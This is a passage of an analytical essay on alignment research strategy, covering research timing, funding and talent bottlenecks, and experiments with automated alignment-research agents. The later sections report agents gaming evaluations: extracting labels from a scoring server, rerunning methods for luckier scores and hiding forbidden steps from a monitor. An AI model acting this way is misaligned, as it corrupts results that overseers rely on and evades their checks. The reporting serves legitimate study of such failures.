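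Having many sub-problems doesn't make the field version right if one of them contains most of the difficulty. Suppose alignment requires solving all of three sub-problems, which need 1,000, 10,000 and 500,000 researcher-years. After 11,000 researcher-years, people could have solved two of the three, and many would probably feel that the end was near, with only about 2% of the work done. Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the single-problem model when one discovery matters far more than the rest.

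Alignment probably needs both versions. Work on the models that companies are releasing now looks like many problems, where each solution helps somewhat. Whether methods that work on weaker models will also work on a superintelligence looks more like one large problem of unknown difficulty, and solving the other problems may do little to solve it.

### A researcher now or a researcher later

Cotton-Barratt used the single-problem model to compare a dollar spent on research today with a dollar that a funder invests for a year and then spends on research. Either way, almost the same amount of research is done by the end of next year. Researching now adds a chance of k/z of having the solution a year sooner, where:

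k = (probability of success by y) ÷ ln(y/z)

If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, a dollar spent now gains kB/z, while a dollar invested earns interest, i. Spending now is therefore better as long as kB/z is greater than i.

We can apply this to alignment. At $500,000 per researcher-year, the 10,000 researcher-years so far would have cost $5 billion. Assuming a 50% chance of success by 1,000,000 researcher-years and a 3% interest rate, more research now is worth paying for if an extra year with the solution is worth more than about $1.4 billion to the world. For comparison, Cotton-Barratt roughly estimated that each dollar spent on fusion power research would bring $22 in benefits, allowing for growth in other people's spending.

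But the calculation assumes that if a solution comes late, people lose only the benefits they would have had in the meantime. That is reasonable for fusion. If people need to align superintelligence before somebody builds it, though, a solution that comes a year late may be worth nothing. Cotton-Barratt mentions a similar exception, breaking a code to read a single message, and recommends a more direct model for such cases.

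With a deadline, what matters is how much work people will have done in total when it arrives. If the deadline comes early, that total is small, and under logarithmic returns each researcher-year has a larger effect. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this to compare work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years later. He asked colleagues for their guesses and took the medians:

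- Early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI.
- An hour of work aimed at early AI was 1.5 times as relevant, because people can see the near future more clearly.
- The later problem would receive ten times as much work in total.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so direct work on the early case was worth about three times as much, even though people thought early AI much less likely. In a second version, where work done today also attracts more workers in future, work on the later case was about one and a half times as valuable. The guesses varied a lot, from 1.4 to 30 for total work.

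Cotton-Barratt warned that the results of these models depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. Replacing the logarithmic curve with the one Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell lowers the first answer from 3.3 to 0.8, which favours the later case. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* describes a more detailed model, in which a single funder maximises the chance that AGI goes well by choosing how much to spend each year on research and on gaining influence.

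### Ord on timing

Research done decades early may address the wrong problem, so Ord recommended in 2014 that people spend the following decade mainly on choosing a direction, building skills and recruiting, and leave more of the research for later. He thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

Cotton-Barratt later gave Ord what Ord called a major additional reason to do some research early. If AI arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on the problem, so an hour of research done now would contribute much more. Early research is therefore a hedge against early AI, and Ord added that the effect can be large.

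Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, keeps the hedge but worries that people in the field may now lean too far towards it. His median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. He gives such AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. He thinks people underrate such projects, which include founding a research field or an organisation. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he called the arrival of such AI the deadline for alignment and said he could not rule it out within nine months.

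A reader of Ord's essay answered that most people should still focus on scenarios where AI arrives early. The reader put a 50% chance on full automation of AI research within five years. They also thought that work aimed at an early deadline usually stays useful if the deadline turns out to be later, while work aimed at a late deadline is less often useful if the deadline comes early. The reader and Ord disagree partly because they expect AI at different times. If the chance of being too late is 50% rather than 20%, a five-year project keeps only half its value.

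### Do problems differ much in how tractable they are?

People choosing between causes often say that one is much less tractable than another. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (Kwa, 2022) uses logarithmic returns to argue that such differences are usually smaller than people claim. Kwa defines tractability as the expected share of a problem solved by doubling the resources spent on it, and takes 10% as typical.

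Doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves about 10% of it. If a problem were ten times more tractable, one doubling would solve it completely, and such problems are rare. If it were ten times less tractable, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, would solve only about 10% of it. Kwa thinks most problems that have a solution are easier than that. Most therefore lie within a factor of ten of the typical figure in either direction, which is a 100-fold range. The worked example for alignment gives 10% to 15% per doubling, near the middle of that range.

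He lists as exceptions problems that have no solution, problems like clearing a pile of rubbish that take a fixed amount of work per unit of progress, and problems like teleportation that nobody has a plan for attacking. One reader noted that MIRI sees no promising angle of attack on the core of alignment, which would make alignment an exception too. Another gave the example of a COVID vaccine, on which nobody had spent anything when the disease appeared. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million obviously would not have protected billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. That reader called logarithmic returns a starting point for someone who doesn't know a problem's structure.

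Kwa gets a narrow range of tractability because he assumes logarithmic returns, so the range does not seem to be separate evidence about alignment. Still, given his claim, it seems that anyone who calls alignment a thousand times less tractable than other problems should be able to name the obstacle that makes it so.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula is wrong when alignment is known to need a minimum amount of routine work. Suppose it needs an unknown amount of research plus 100,000 researcher-years of testing, inspection and repair, the kind of detailed work Dearnaley expects near the end. A field that has done 10,000 researcher-years of work then has no chance of finishing by 20,000, but the formula still gives 15%. The best fix is to apply the formula only to the research and then add the routine work to the result.

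The formula also assumes that researchers have learned only that they haven't finished, when they usually know more than that. Cotton-Barratt points out that nobody expects another $100 spent today to complete fusion power, because physicists can see that the solution isn't that close. If alignment researchers can see that nothing below 30,000 researcher-years will be enough, doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 has no chance of success, but doubling from 30,000 to 60,000 has a 20% chance instead of 15%. He thinks this error matters less for deciding whether to fund research, since a researcher-year added now still brings the solution closer. That is true only if later work builds on it.

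Some readers of Kwa's essay disagreed about how much a lack of progress should lower the estimated chance of solving a problem. One thought a high-school student who had spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem and tried every tool they knew could reasonably put the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours below 1%. The chance would be higher if the student could learn new methods. Alignment researchers are more like a student who can still learn new methods, because they keep getting new tools and new models to study.

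Finally, z is supposed to measure effort, but a count of researchers measures it poorly. People differ in ability, duplicate each other's work and sometimes work on things that turn out not to matter. One of Kwa's readers estimated that serious technical work on alignment had come to about 100,000 hours, or roughly 50 researcher-years, while acknowledging that the field had since grown. Replacing 10,000 with 50 in the worked example lowers the chance that the next doubling solves the problem only from 15% to 7%, but it raises the chance that one more researcher-year does so from 1 in 46,000 to about 1 in 500. The model's estimates for doublings are therefore fairly stable, while its estimates of the value of hiring one more person vary widely. The model also treats work done at the same time as equal to work done in sequence, so it leaves out the serial limits that worry Soares.

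### When to go back to an abandoned approach

Cotton-Barratt's model treats all work as a single total, so it can't help researchers decide what to try next. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a solver who spends resources to come up with each approach and divides effort among them. The solver doesn't know which approaches are valid and which can never work, or whether the problem is easy or hard. A valid approach tends to succeed sooner on an easy problem than on a hard one. If an approach hasn't succeeded yet, the solver can't tell whether the approach is invalid or the problem is hard.

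If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on one approach for a fixed amount of effort, then drop it permanently.

Wu proves that solvers who don't know how hard the problem is should return to approaches they have set aside. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being valid and the problem has a 50% chance of being easy. A year's work on a valid approach succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. After one failed year on approach A, the chance that A is valid falls from 50% to 33%. If a year on approach B also fails, the problem is more likely to be hard, and a year without success on a hard problem is only weak evidence against an approach. The chance that A is valid therefore rises to 38% without any further work on A.

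A new approach has also become less attractive. Its chance of succeeding within a year was 25% at the start, and after the two failures it is 15%. Since each new approach takes resources to develop, more work on the old ones eventually becomes the better choice. In Wu's optimal plan, the solver works on A up to a threshold, brings B up to the same level, and then works on both together up to a higher threshold before starting a third approach. The threshold rises with each new approach.

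Wu also finds that the solver should never stop looking for new approaches if the hard version of the problem is solvable. After enough failed work on the existing approaches, the most likely explanation is that all of them are flawed, and failure on a flawed approach isn't evidence of how hard the problem is. The solver's estimate of the difficulty then moves back towards its starting point, and a new approach looks worthwhile again. If the hard version is impossible, the solver stops looking for new approaches after a limited number and keeps working on the ones it has.

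This is relevant to programmes such as the one MIRI gave up in 2020, when Soares couldn't tell whether the theory, the execution or the difficulty of the subject was to blame. If other approaches keep failing too, that is some reason to look at MIRI's again, but not a strong one, because Wu assumes that the solver recognises success at once, and an alignment researcher might not. His basic model also treats approaches as equally promising at the start and valid or invalid independently of each other, while many alignment approaches share assumptions about how results carry over to stronger systems.

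Wu's results about funding may be easier to apply. Someone who works for a funder and receives only part of the value of success tries too few new approaches and spends too long on each. The funder can encourage them to try more approaches at the start by offering a larger share for early success.

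## Which resource is holding the research back?

Alignment research needs money, people, questions worth working on, computing power and models to study, and more of one may achieve nothing if the field is short of another. A count of researcher-years misses this because it treats effort as a single quantity. The people who fund, train and employ alignment researchers disagree about where the shortage is, and many of them would benefit if others accepted their answer.

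### How many people do the research

Dearnaley started from Stephen McAleese's 2025 estimate that about 600 people did full-time technical work on AI safety and another 500 did related work such as policy. The figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. McAleese searched for organisations that focus on safety or contribute significantly to it, looked at their staff pages and publications, and guessed how many people at each one worked full time on safety. The curve he fitted to the technical figures grows by 21% a year, slightly less than the roughly 26% implied by doubling in three years.

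The real total is probably higher. The count leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time, and academics whose groups don't call themselves safety organisations. A member of one university centre estimated that the centre had 18 technical safety researchers, while McAleese counted 10. Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, and calculated that the true figure for 2025 could be 50% to 100% higher than his count. The growth rate is also uncertain, because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had as many staff as it has now. That gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, which makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow.

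Newer figures cover only parts of the field. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had trained more than 450 people before its summer 2026 programme. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants for AI safety and biosecurity by November 2026, all but 27 of them that year. Many more people are clearly trying to enter the field, although receiving a small grant is not the same as having a job in it.

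In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, compared the 300 alignment researchers of the time with at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. He was even more worried about what the 300 were doing, because he thought barely anyone was working on the core problem of aligning systems too capable for people to supervise. Most were doing theory with little connection to real models, or developing techniques that he expected to fail on superhuman ones. The number of alignment researchers has doubled since then, but that doesn't resolve his concern, because the added researchers may not be working on the core problem.

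### A test for shortages

A resource is holding the research back if adding more of it alone would make the research go faster. Suppose a group can afford 30 junior researchers and has computing power for 20, but has only three research leads, who can each supervise five people. It can use only 15 juniors. More money for junior salaries wouldn't change that, but a fourth lead would raise the number to 20. A fifth lead wouldn't raise it further, because the group has computing power for only 20.

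Two groups can therefore disagree about which resource is short and both be right about their own situation. Money also complicates the test because it buys other resources at different speeds. A group can rent more chips within days but may need months to hire a research lead, and it can't buy access at any price to a model whose owner refuses to share it.

A long queue of applicants doesn't show which resource is scarce either. A programme that rejects 95% of its applicants may lack money or supervisors, or most of them may be unsuitable.

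### Money

Funding has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Manifund, which is itself a small funder, gives these figures, many of them its own best guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
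| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals overstate what alignment research receives. Some funders give to others on the list, Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and several funders also pay for policy work. As of 1 November, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. But at $500,000 per researcher-year, even a quarter of the 2026 total would pay for about 900 researchers, 50% more than McAleese's technical count.

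Governments provide much less. The UK has its £27 million Alignment Project. The American defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers US universities about $1.5 million per project for a year of work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

New projects can still fail for lack of small sums. In 2026 a scheme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and divided $1 million among 33 of them. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding 58 projects at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million. A fund for research on corrigibility, which means building AI that accepts correction, supported eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

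Many funders say they have too few people to give their money away. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend. Both sources have an interest in the answer. Hazell had just left Coefficient and was about to join Astralis, and 80,000 Hours gives career advice and gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

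Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient when it was still called Open Philanthropy, admitted that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its spending. This is more convincing because he was criticizing his own employer. He also said that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

Giving another $100 million to the largest foundation would probably speed up research very little, while giving $2 million to a small fund with a list of endorsed projects might help immediately. Some funders get around the shortage of grantmakers by delegating. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people approve grants from personal budgets of $400,000 to $500,000, and has raised their combined budget from $4 million to about $20 million.

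Money could become scarce again. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted guessed the chance was above 10%. Chen suspects that several of the largest donors have much of their wealth in AI, so they could lose money at the same time.

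### People

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that the field has too few senior researchers who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before supervision gets worse. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, and newcomers have few ways to reach that level of independence.

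Job advertisements fit this account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), a personal project, examined 69 open roles at eight organisations in June. About 46% had explicitly senior titles, and only 6% were open to people early in their careers.

MATS has a stake in this conclusion because it trains researchers, depends on donations, and calls AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems in its recruitment notice. Its staff have also held this view for some time. In the memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023), one of MATS's leaders, argued that the number of research leads limits how many lines of work the field can pursue at once, whereas junior researchers mostly speed up existing lines. One of his examples comes close to a real test of this claim. When a single researcher joined MIRI, it immediately hired five more people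 despite a long hiring freeze.

There is no shortage of applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, compared with 1,184 four cohorts earlier. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 1,059 people reached the final stage and about 120 received offers. MATS had already screened those 1,059 twice, partly with language models, so it probably rejected some people who could have done good work, though nobody knows how many.

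Judging roughly by MATS's own figures, people willing to mentor seem less scarce than the interviews suggest. In summer 2025 MATS had 57 mentors and 98 fellows. A year later it planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows, which is 75% more mentors but only 22% more fellows. If mentors had been the only limit and each had taken on as many fellows as before, MATS could have accepted about 170. Either something else ran short, such as money, or MATS chose to give each fellow more supervision. In 2025 it also had 115 prospective mentors and used half of them. However, some of the others may have been unsuitable, and mentoring someone for a summer is much easier than supervising an employee for years.

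Hiring practices may cause part of the shortage. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One organisation received 670 applications for one job, yet interviewees described posts that stayed empty for months. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a role managing a small team. A hiring manager said that at least 20 people in each round looked qualified straight away, and some organisations openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire.

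Candidates who failed to get jobs have a reason to blame the process, and most of those interviewed had responded to an earlier article on the same subject. They came from fields such as law, policy and technology, so their experience may not apply to research posts. However, MATS, whose interviews focused on technical work, also found larger organisations that could have supervised more staff but didn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. Those organisations could grow without anyone training new researchers.

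Experienced supervisors are probably the scarcest people in the field, though the shortage is smaller than employers' empty posts make it look.

### Ideas

Other people think the field lacks good questions. Wentworth's search for his next foothold is an example, and Aschenbrenner's complaint about the core problem was partly about this. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) wishes the typical safety researcher would tackle more ambitious problems, and thinks that jobs and grants reward people for choosing less risky ones. Researchers with ambitious programmes would benefit if funders agreed with him.

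Favaloro's difficulty in finding excellent projects supports this view. So does a forecast by most of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed. They expect people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

But for now the same organisations mostly want people who can quickly run experiments on established agendas, which suggests they have more ideas than staff to test them. Funders also publish lists of the work they want done. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* sorts its topics into five groups, including model transparency and sophisticated misbehaviour in language models. Coefficient Giving wrote of "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" in its call for founders.

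Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected that Braun praised ambition without naming the directions he was glad people had tried. Shlegeris thinks mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, was probably bad for the field because the people working on it could have done something more useful. He also thinks that seeming ambitious made the research worse. If he is right, encouraging ambition doesn't by itself produce better ideas.

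The lists don't fully answer the complaint either, because they name topics rather than precise questions. Readers can't tell from the topic "model transparency" what result would count as success, whereas mathematicians know what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must show.

Nobody can deliberately test whether a lack of ideas is holding the research back, because a funder can't add a good question and keep everything else the same. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where AI systems solved many old problems in 2026 once people had stated them precisely. A precise question about alignment would probably lead to far more progress today than in 2023, at least if a program could check the answer. A lack of good questions is therefore a more plausible limit than it used to be, even if AI can help with only some kinds of research task.

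### Computing power

Academic and non-profit researchers have very little computing power compared with AI companies. MATS offered each of its 120 fellows $12,000 of computing for summer 2026, or about $1.4 million in total. According to *最安全的AI公司，也守不住安全承诺* (2026), an article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, Anthropic signed contracts within 11 months for at least 14.8 gigawatts of computing capacity, which could cost up to $517 billion, mostly spread over the next decade.

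The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, because companies use most of their chips to train commercial models and serve customers. Safety teams inside a company can also run short of computing power, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. Many alignment experiments need only a small model, so a thousand times the computing power wouldn't make them a thousand times as useful.

MATS's budget suggests that a larger allowance would still help. For summer 2027 MATS has doubled the allowance to $24,000 per fellow, while raising the stipend by only 28%, from $15,000 to $19,200. It could have spent the extra money on more places. The choice shows what an organisation with a fixed budget and years of experience thinks its fellows lack, though it doesn't prove that the research will go faster.

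Companies have begun to give computing power away. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's training service, Tinker, for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Both companies gain if researchers get used to their products, but NVIDIA's promise is still worth more each year than the UK's whole Alignment Project.

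Most outside groups lack computing power because they lack money, and donors can fix that faster than they can fix a shortage of supervisors. But no alignment charity can afford experiments that require training a model as large as the leading companies' own.

### Access to models

What outside researchers can study depends on how much a developer shares. With an open-weight model, they can examine its internal workings, retrain it and deliberately make it misbehave. With most commercial models, they can send in text and read the replies, but can't look inside. They can't study a model that a company keeps for its own use unless the company invites them.

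The strongest argument that access matters is that some problems exist only inside the companies. A safety method for a commercial model has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS Research concluded from its interviews that nobody outside the leading companies can study this problem.

AI companies sometimes give outsiders access, but on the companies' own terms. Stan reports that after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and one other group to investigate. Redwood's funding comes from Coefficient, which should make it easier for Redwood to criticise OpenAI, but OpenAI still chose its investigators, and a company benefits from choosing who examines its failures.

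The Survival and Flourishing Fund is trying to make access less dependent on invitations. It has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which rival AI companies help check each other for risks such as a model escaping its test environment. The inspections would happen before a model's release, under independent supervision. The prize would mainly relieve a shortage of outside checks, since some inspectors would already have access to powerful models of their own.

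The companies' own researchers already have this access and have not solved alignment, but giving it to outsiders would add people who can do the same work and let someone without a commercial interest check the companies' claims. Some newcomers already get into the companies through training schemes. The mentors for MATS's next summer programme include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

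How much researchers lose by not having access to the strongest models depends on whether results from weaker models apply to stronger ones. If they do, researchers can do most of the work on open-weight models and test it on stronger models later. If the dangerous behaviour appears only in the strongest models, a researcher without access could spend years on a problem that the strongest models don't have.

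### From money to people

The history of Timaeus shows how quickly one shortage can replace another. In August 2023 it needed money to start, and four people who directed grants through Manifund gave it $143,000. Two years later McAleese counted eight people working there, and in 2026 it became part of Resolution. At $500,000 per researcher-year, even the 80 staff that Resolution hopes for would cost $80 million over two full years, which is half of its $160 million grant, although automated research could use up much of the rest. A few more good research leads might now make a difference to Resolution, but another $143,000 would make almost none.

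Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that this first grant alone justified all $5.2 million its regranting programme has given away. But Manifund picked its biggest success as its example, and most small grants will not lead to anything like Resolution. Still, the case shows that money can limit a new group even when a larger one can't spend what it has. If Resolution fills its posts, it may run short of ideas next, since it has not yet settled on one approach.

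## How much can AI researchers shorten the work?

The alignment field could try to make up for its shortage of experienced researchers by building automated alignment researchers. These are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human help. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build one with roughly human ability, and in 2026 researchers at Anthropic published two experiments with early versions.

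### More copies and faster thinking

AI could save time because a company can run many copies of a model at once, and each copy may think faster than a person. Faster thinking would also shorten steps that have to follow one another. In Soares's example, alignment needs 900 researcher-years of work that people can divide up, plus four pieces that take 25 years each. A thousand copies with a researcher's skill and speed would finish the divisible work in under a year, but the four pieces, done at the same time, would still take 25 years. If the copies thought ten times as fast, they could in principle finish those pieces in 2.5 years.

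They would manage that only if experiments and checking kept pace. Suppose 15 of the 25 years are spent thinking, and the other ten are spent waiting for experiments to finish and for people to check the results. Thinking ten times as fast would then cut the total only to 11.5 years (1.5 + 10).

Amdahl's law gives a similar answer for a whole project. If AI does 70% of the work ten times as fast and the other 30% takes as long as before, the project takes 37% of the original time (0.07 + 0.30), so it runs about 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would run only about 3.3 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the other 30% instead would help more, making the project about 4.5 times as fast.

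MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build an iPhone app and get it into the App Store. Development took 45 minutes and cost $25, but the whole job cost about $1,000, so free development would have saved only about 2.5%.

### Nine agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of a problem people will face if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. In the worst case, the stronger model copies the mistakes and does no better than the weak one. Researchers want a method that lets the stronger model do as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

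They score each method by how much of the difference it makes up:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task where the model judges which of two chat replies is better. Their best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. They came up with their own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. After five days they had recovered 97% of it. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

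At 2,000 hours to a working year, agents would cost $44,000 per researcher-year, less than a tenth of the $500,000 that a human researcher might cost. Buying as many agent-hours as people have worked in the field since 2001, by Dearnaley's middle estimate, would cost $440 million. That would be a bargain if an agent-hour were worth as much as a human hour across all of alignment research, but this experiment can't show this.

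The contest also favored the agents. They worked far more hours than the two people and started with the people's code. They could submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on that test.

Nine copies of a model are also less independent of each other than nine human researchers would be. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had. A fixed workflow also made the results worse, because it stopped agents from running a small test before committing to a large experiment.

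The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code, still twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. Performance rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had recovered 78% of the gap, so the 97% method may never have been tested at that scale. They suspect the gain was small because they used a simple way of reading the model's preferences. It may also be, they say, that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work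 with.

The agents also cheated. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On code, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair.

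### Ten alignment failures

In a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open-weight models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

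The table gives the share of the distance to a perfect score that the best method covered:

| Failure | Behaviour that researchers wanted to remove | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
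| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acting harmfully or covertly for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
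| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each figure combines three to five benchmarks, and the score is zero if a method fails to improve on any one of them. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment produced, though even the largest of the larger models were small by commercial standards.

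For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, not counting the training chips, while the people earned $150 an hour.

However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which are much more likely to include a lucky score than six are. On deception, Anthropic reports that the human ideas closed only 20% of the gap on average, but the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest.

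They also ran a test closer to Leike's plan, in which each model helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable than Claude Opus 4.8 by Epoch AI's index, had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same automated audit that the researchers used to measure success, and the audit covered only the ten failures. No one checked whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning, when Hubinger expects the worst problems.

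A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records of the agents' work, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score. In others, the agent copied the format of the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of these became a method that the study reports. The 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

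### Which part of the research do these results cover?

The researcher David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides alignment research into four kinds of task:

- Specified execution means carrying out work that somebody has already described, such as running a set of tests on a new model.
- Open-ended technical work means finding a way forward within a known area, such as designing a new test for sycophancy or choosing a strategy for a proof.
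- Formalisation means turning a vague worry into a precise question. An example is defining "deceptive alignment" so exactly that people can be confident a test measures it.
- Strategic judgement means deciding which directions deserve the effort.

In both experiments the agents did nearly all of the execution and much open-ended technical work, while people formalised the problems and made the strategic choices. OpenAI's researchers had devised the weak-to-strong score in 2023 for their own experiments, and Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures and checked the benchmarks for each.

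Chen and colleagues tested whether human guidance helped by starting 30 runs from a human idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that agents need little help choosing a method once they have a good metric to improve. But the agents' own choices were often conventional, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique.

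Leike and Africa seem to disagree about how much of the work remains. Leike says that decisions based on research taste take up a very small part of his team's time. Africa thinks most of the research he knows is stuck at formalisation, and says that three of the five agendas he considered had not yet found the right precise questions. Both could be right, because a task can take few hours and still delay everything else. Suppose decisions based on research taste take 5% of the hours and AI does everything else ten times as fast. Research then goes 6.9 times as fast, and those decisions take up about a third of the new total time.

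Africa published dated forecasts in March 2026, so we can partly check them:

| Forecast | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will do nearly all specified execution within 6 to 12 months | On course for small experiments, with three months left |
| Mathematical work will lag behind machine learning experiments by 6 to 12 months | Wrong for problems that people have stated precisely |
| AI will roughly double the speed of formalisation, with no sudden jump within 18 months | Too early to judge, and no good measure exists |
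| AI will not take over much research taste within 18 months | Too early to judge |

Africa's forecast about mathematics soon proved wrong. Four months after he made it, AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. But his reasoning partly holds. He thought AI would automate a task sooner if people could state the problem clearly and easily verify the result, and few problems fit that description better than an open conjecture in a form that a computer can check. When the task is to formalise a worry about deceptive AI, the problem is hard to state clearly and the result is hard to verify.

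Africa also forecast the length of software tasks AI could complete by October, measured by how long a human expert would need. His three scenarios gave about 30, 48 and 96 hours, up from 14.5 hours in March. Leading models now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but that is too imprecise to show which scenario was right. He already considered the standard test close to its limit.

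### Has AI made research faster?

So far the large speedups come from single tasks, and evidence about whole research programmes is much weaker. For example, Google finished one complicated code migration six times as fast as it could have a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

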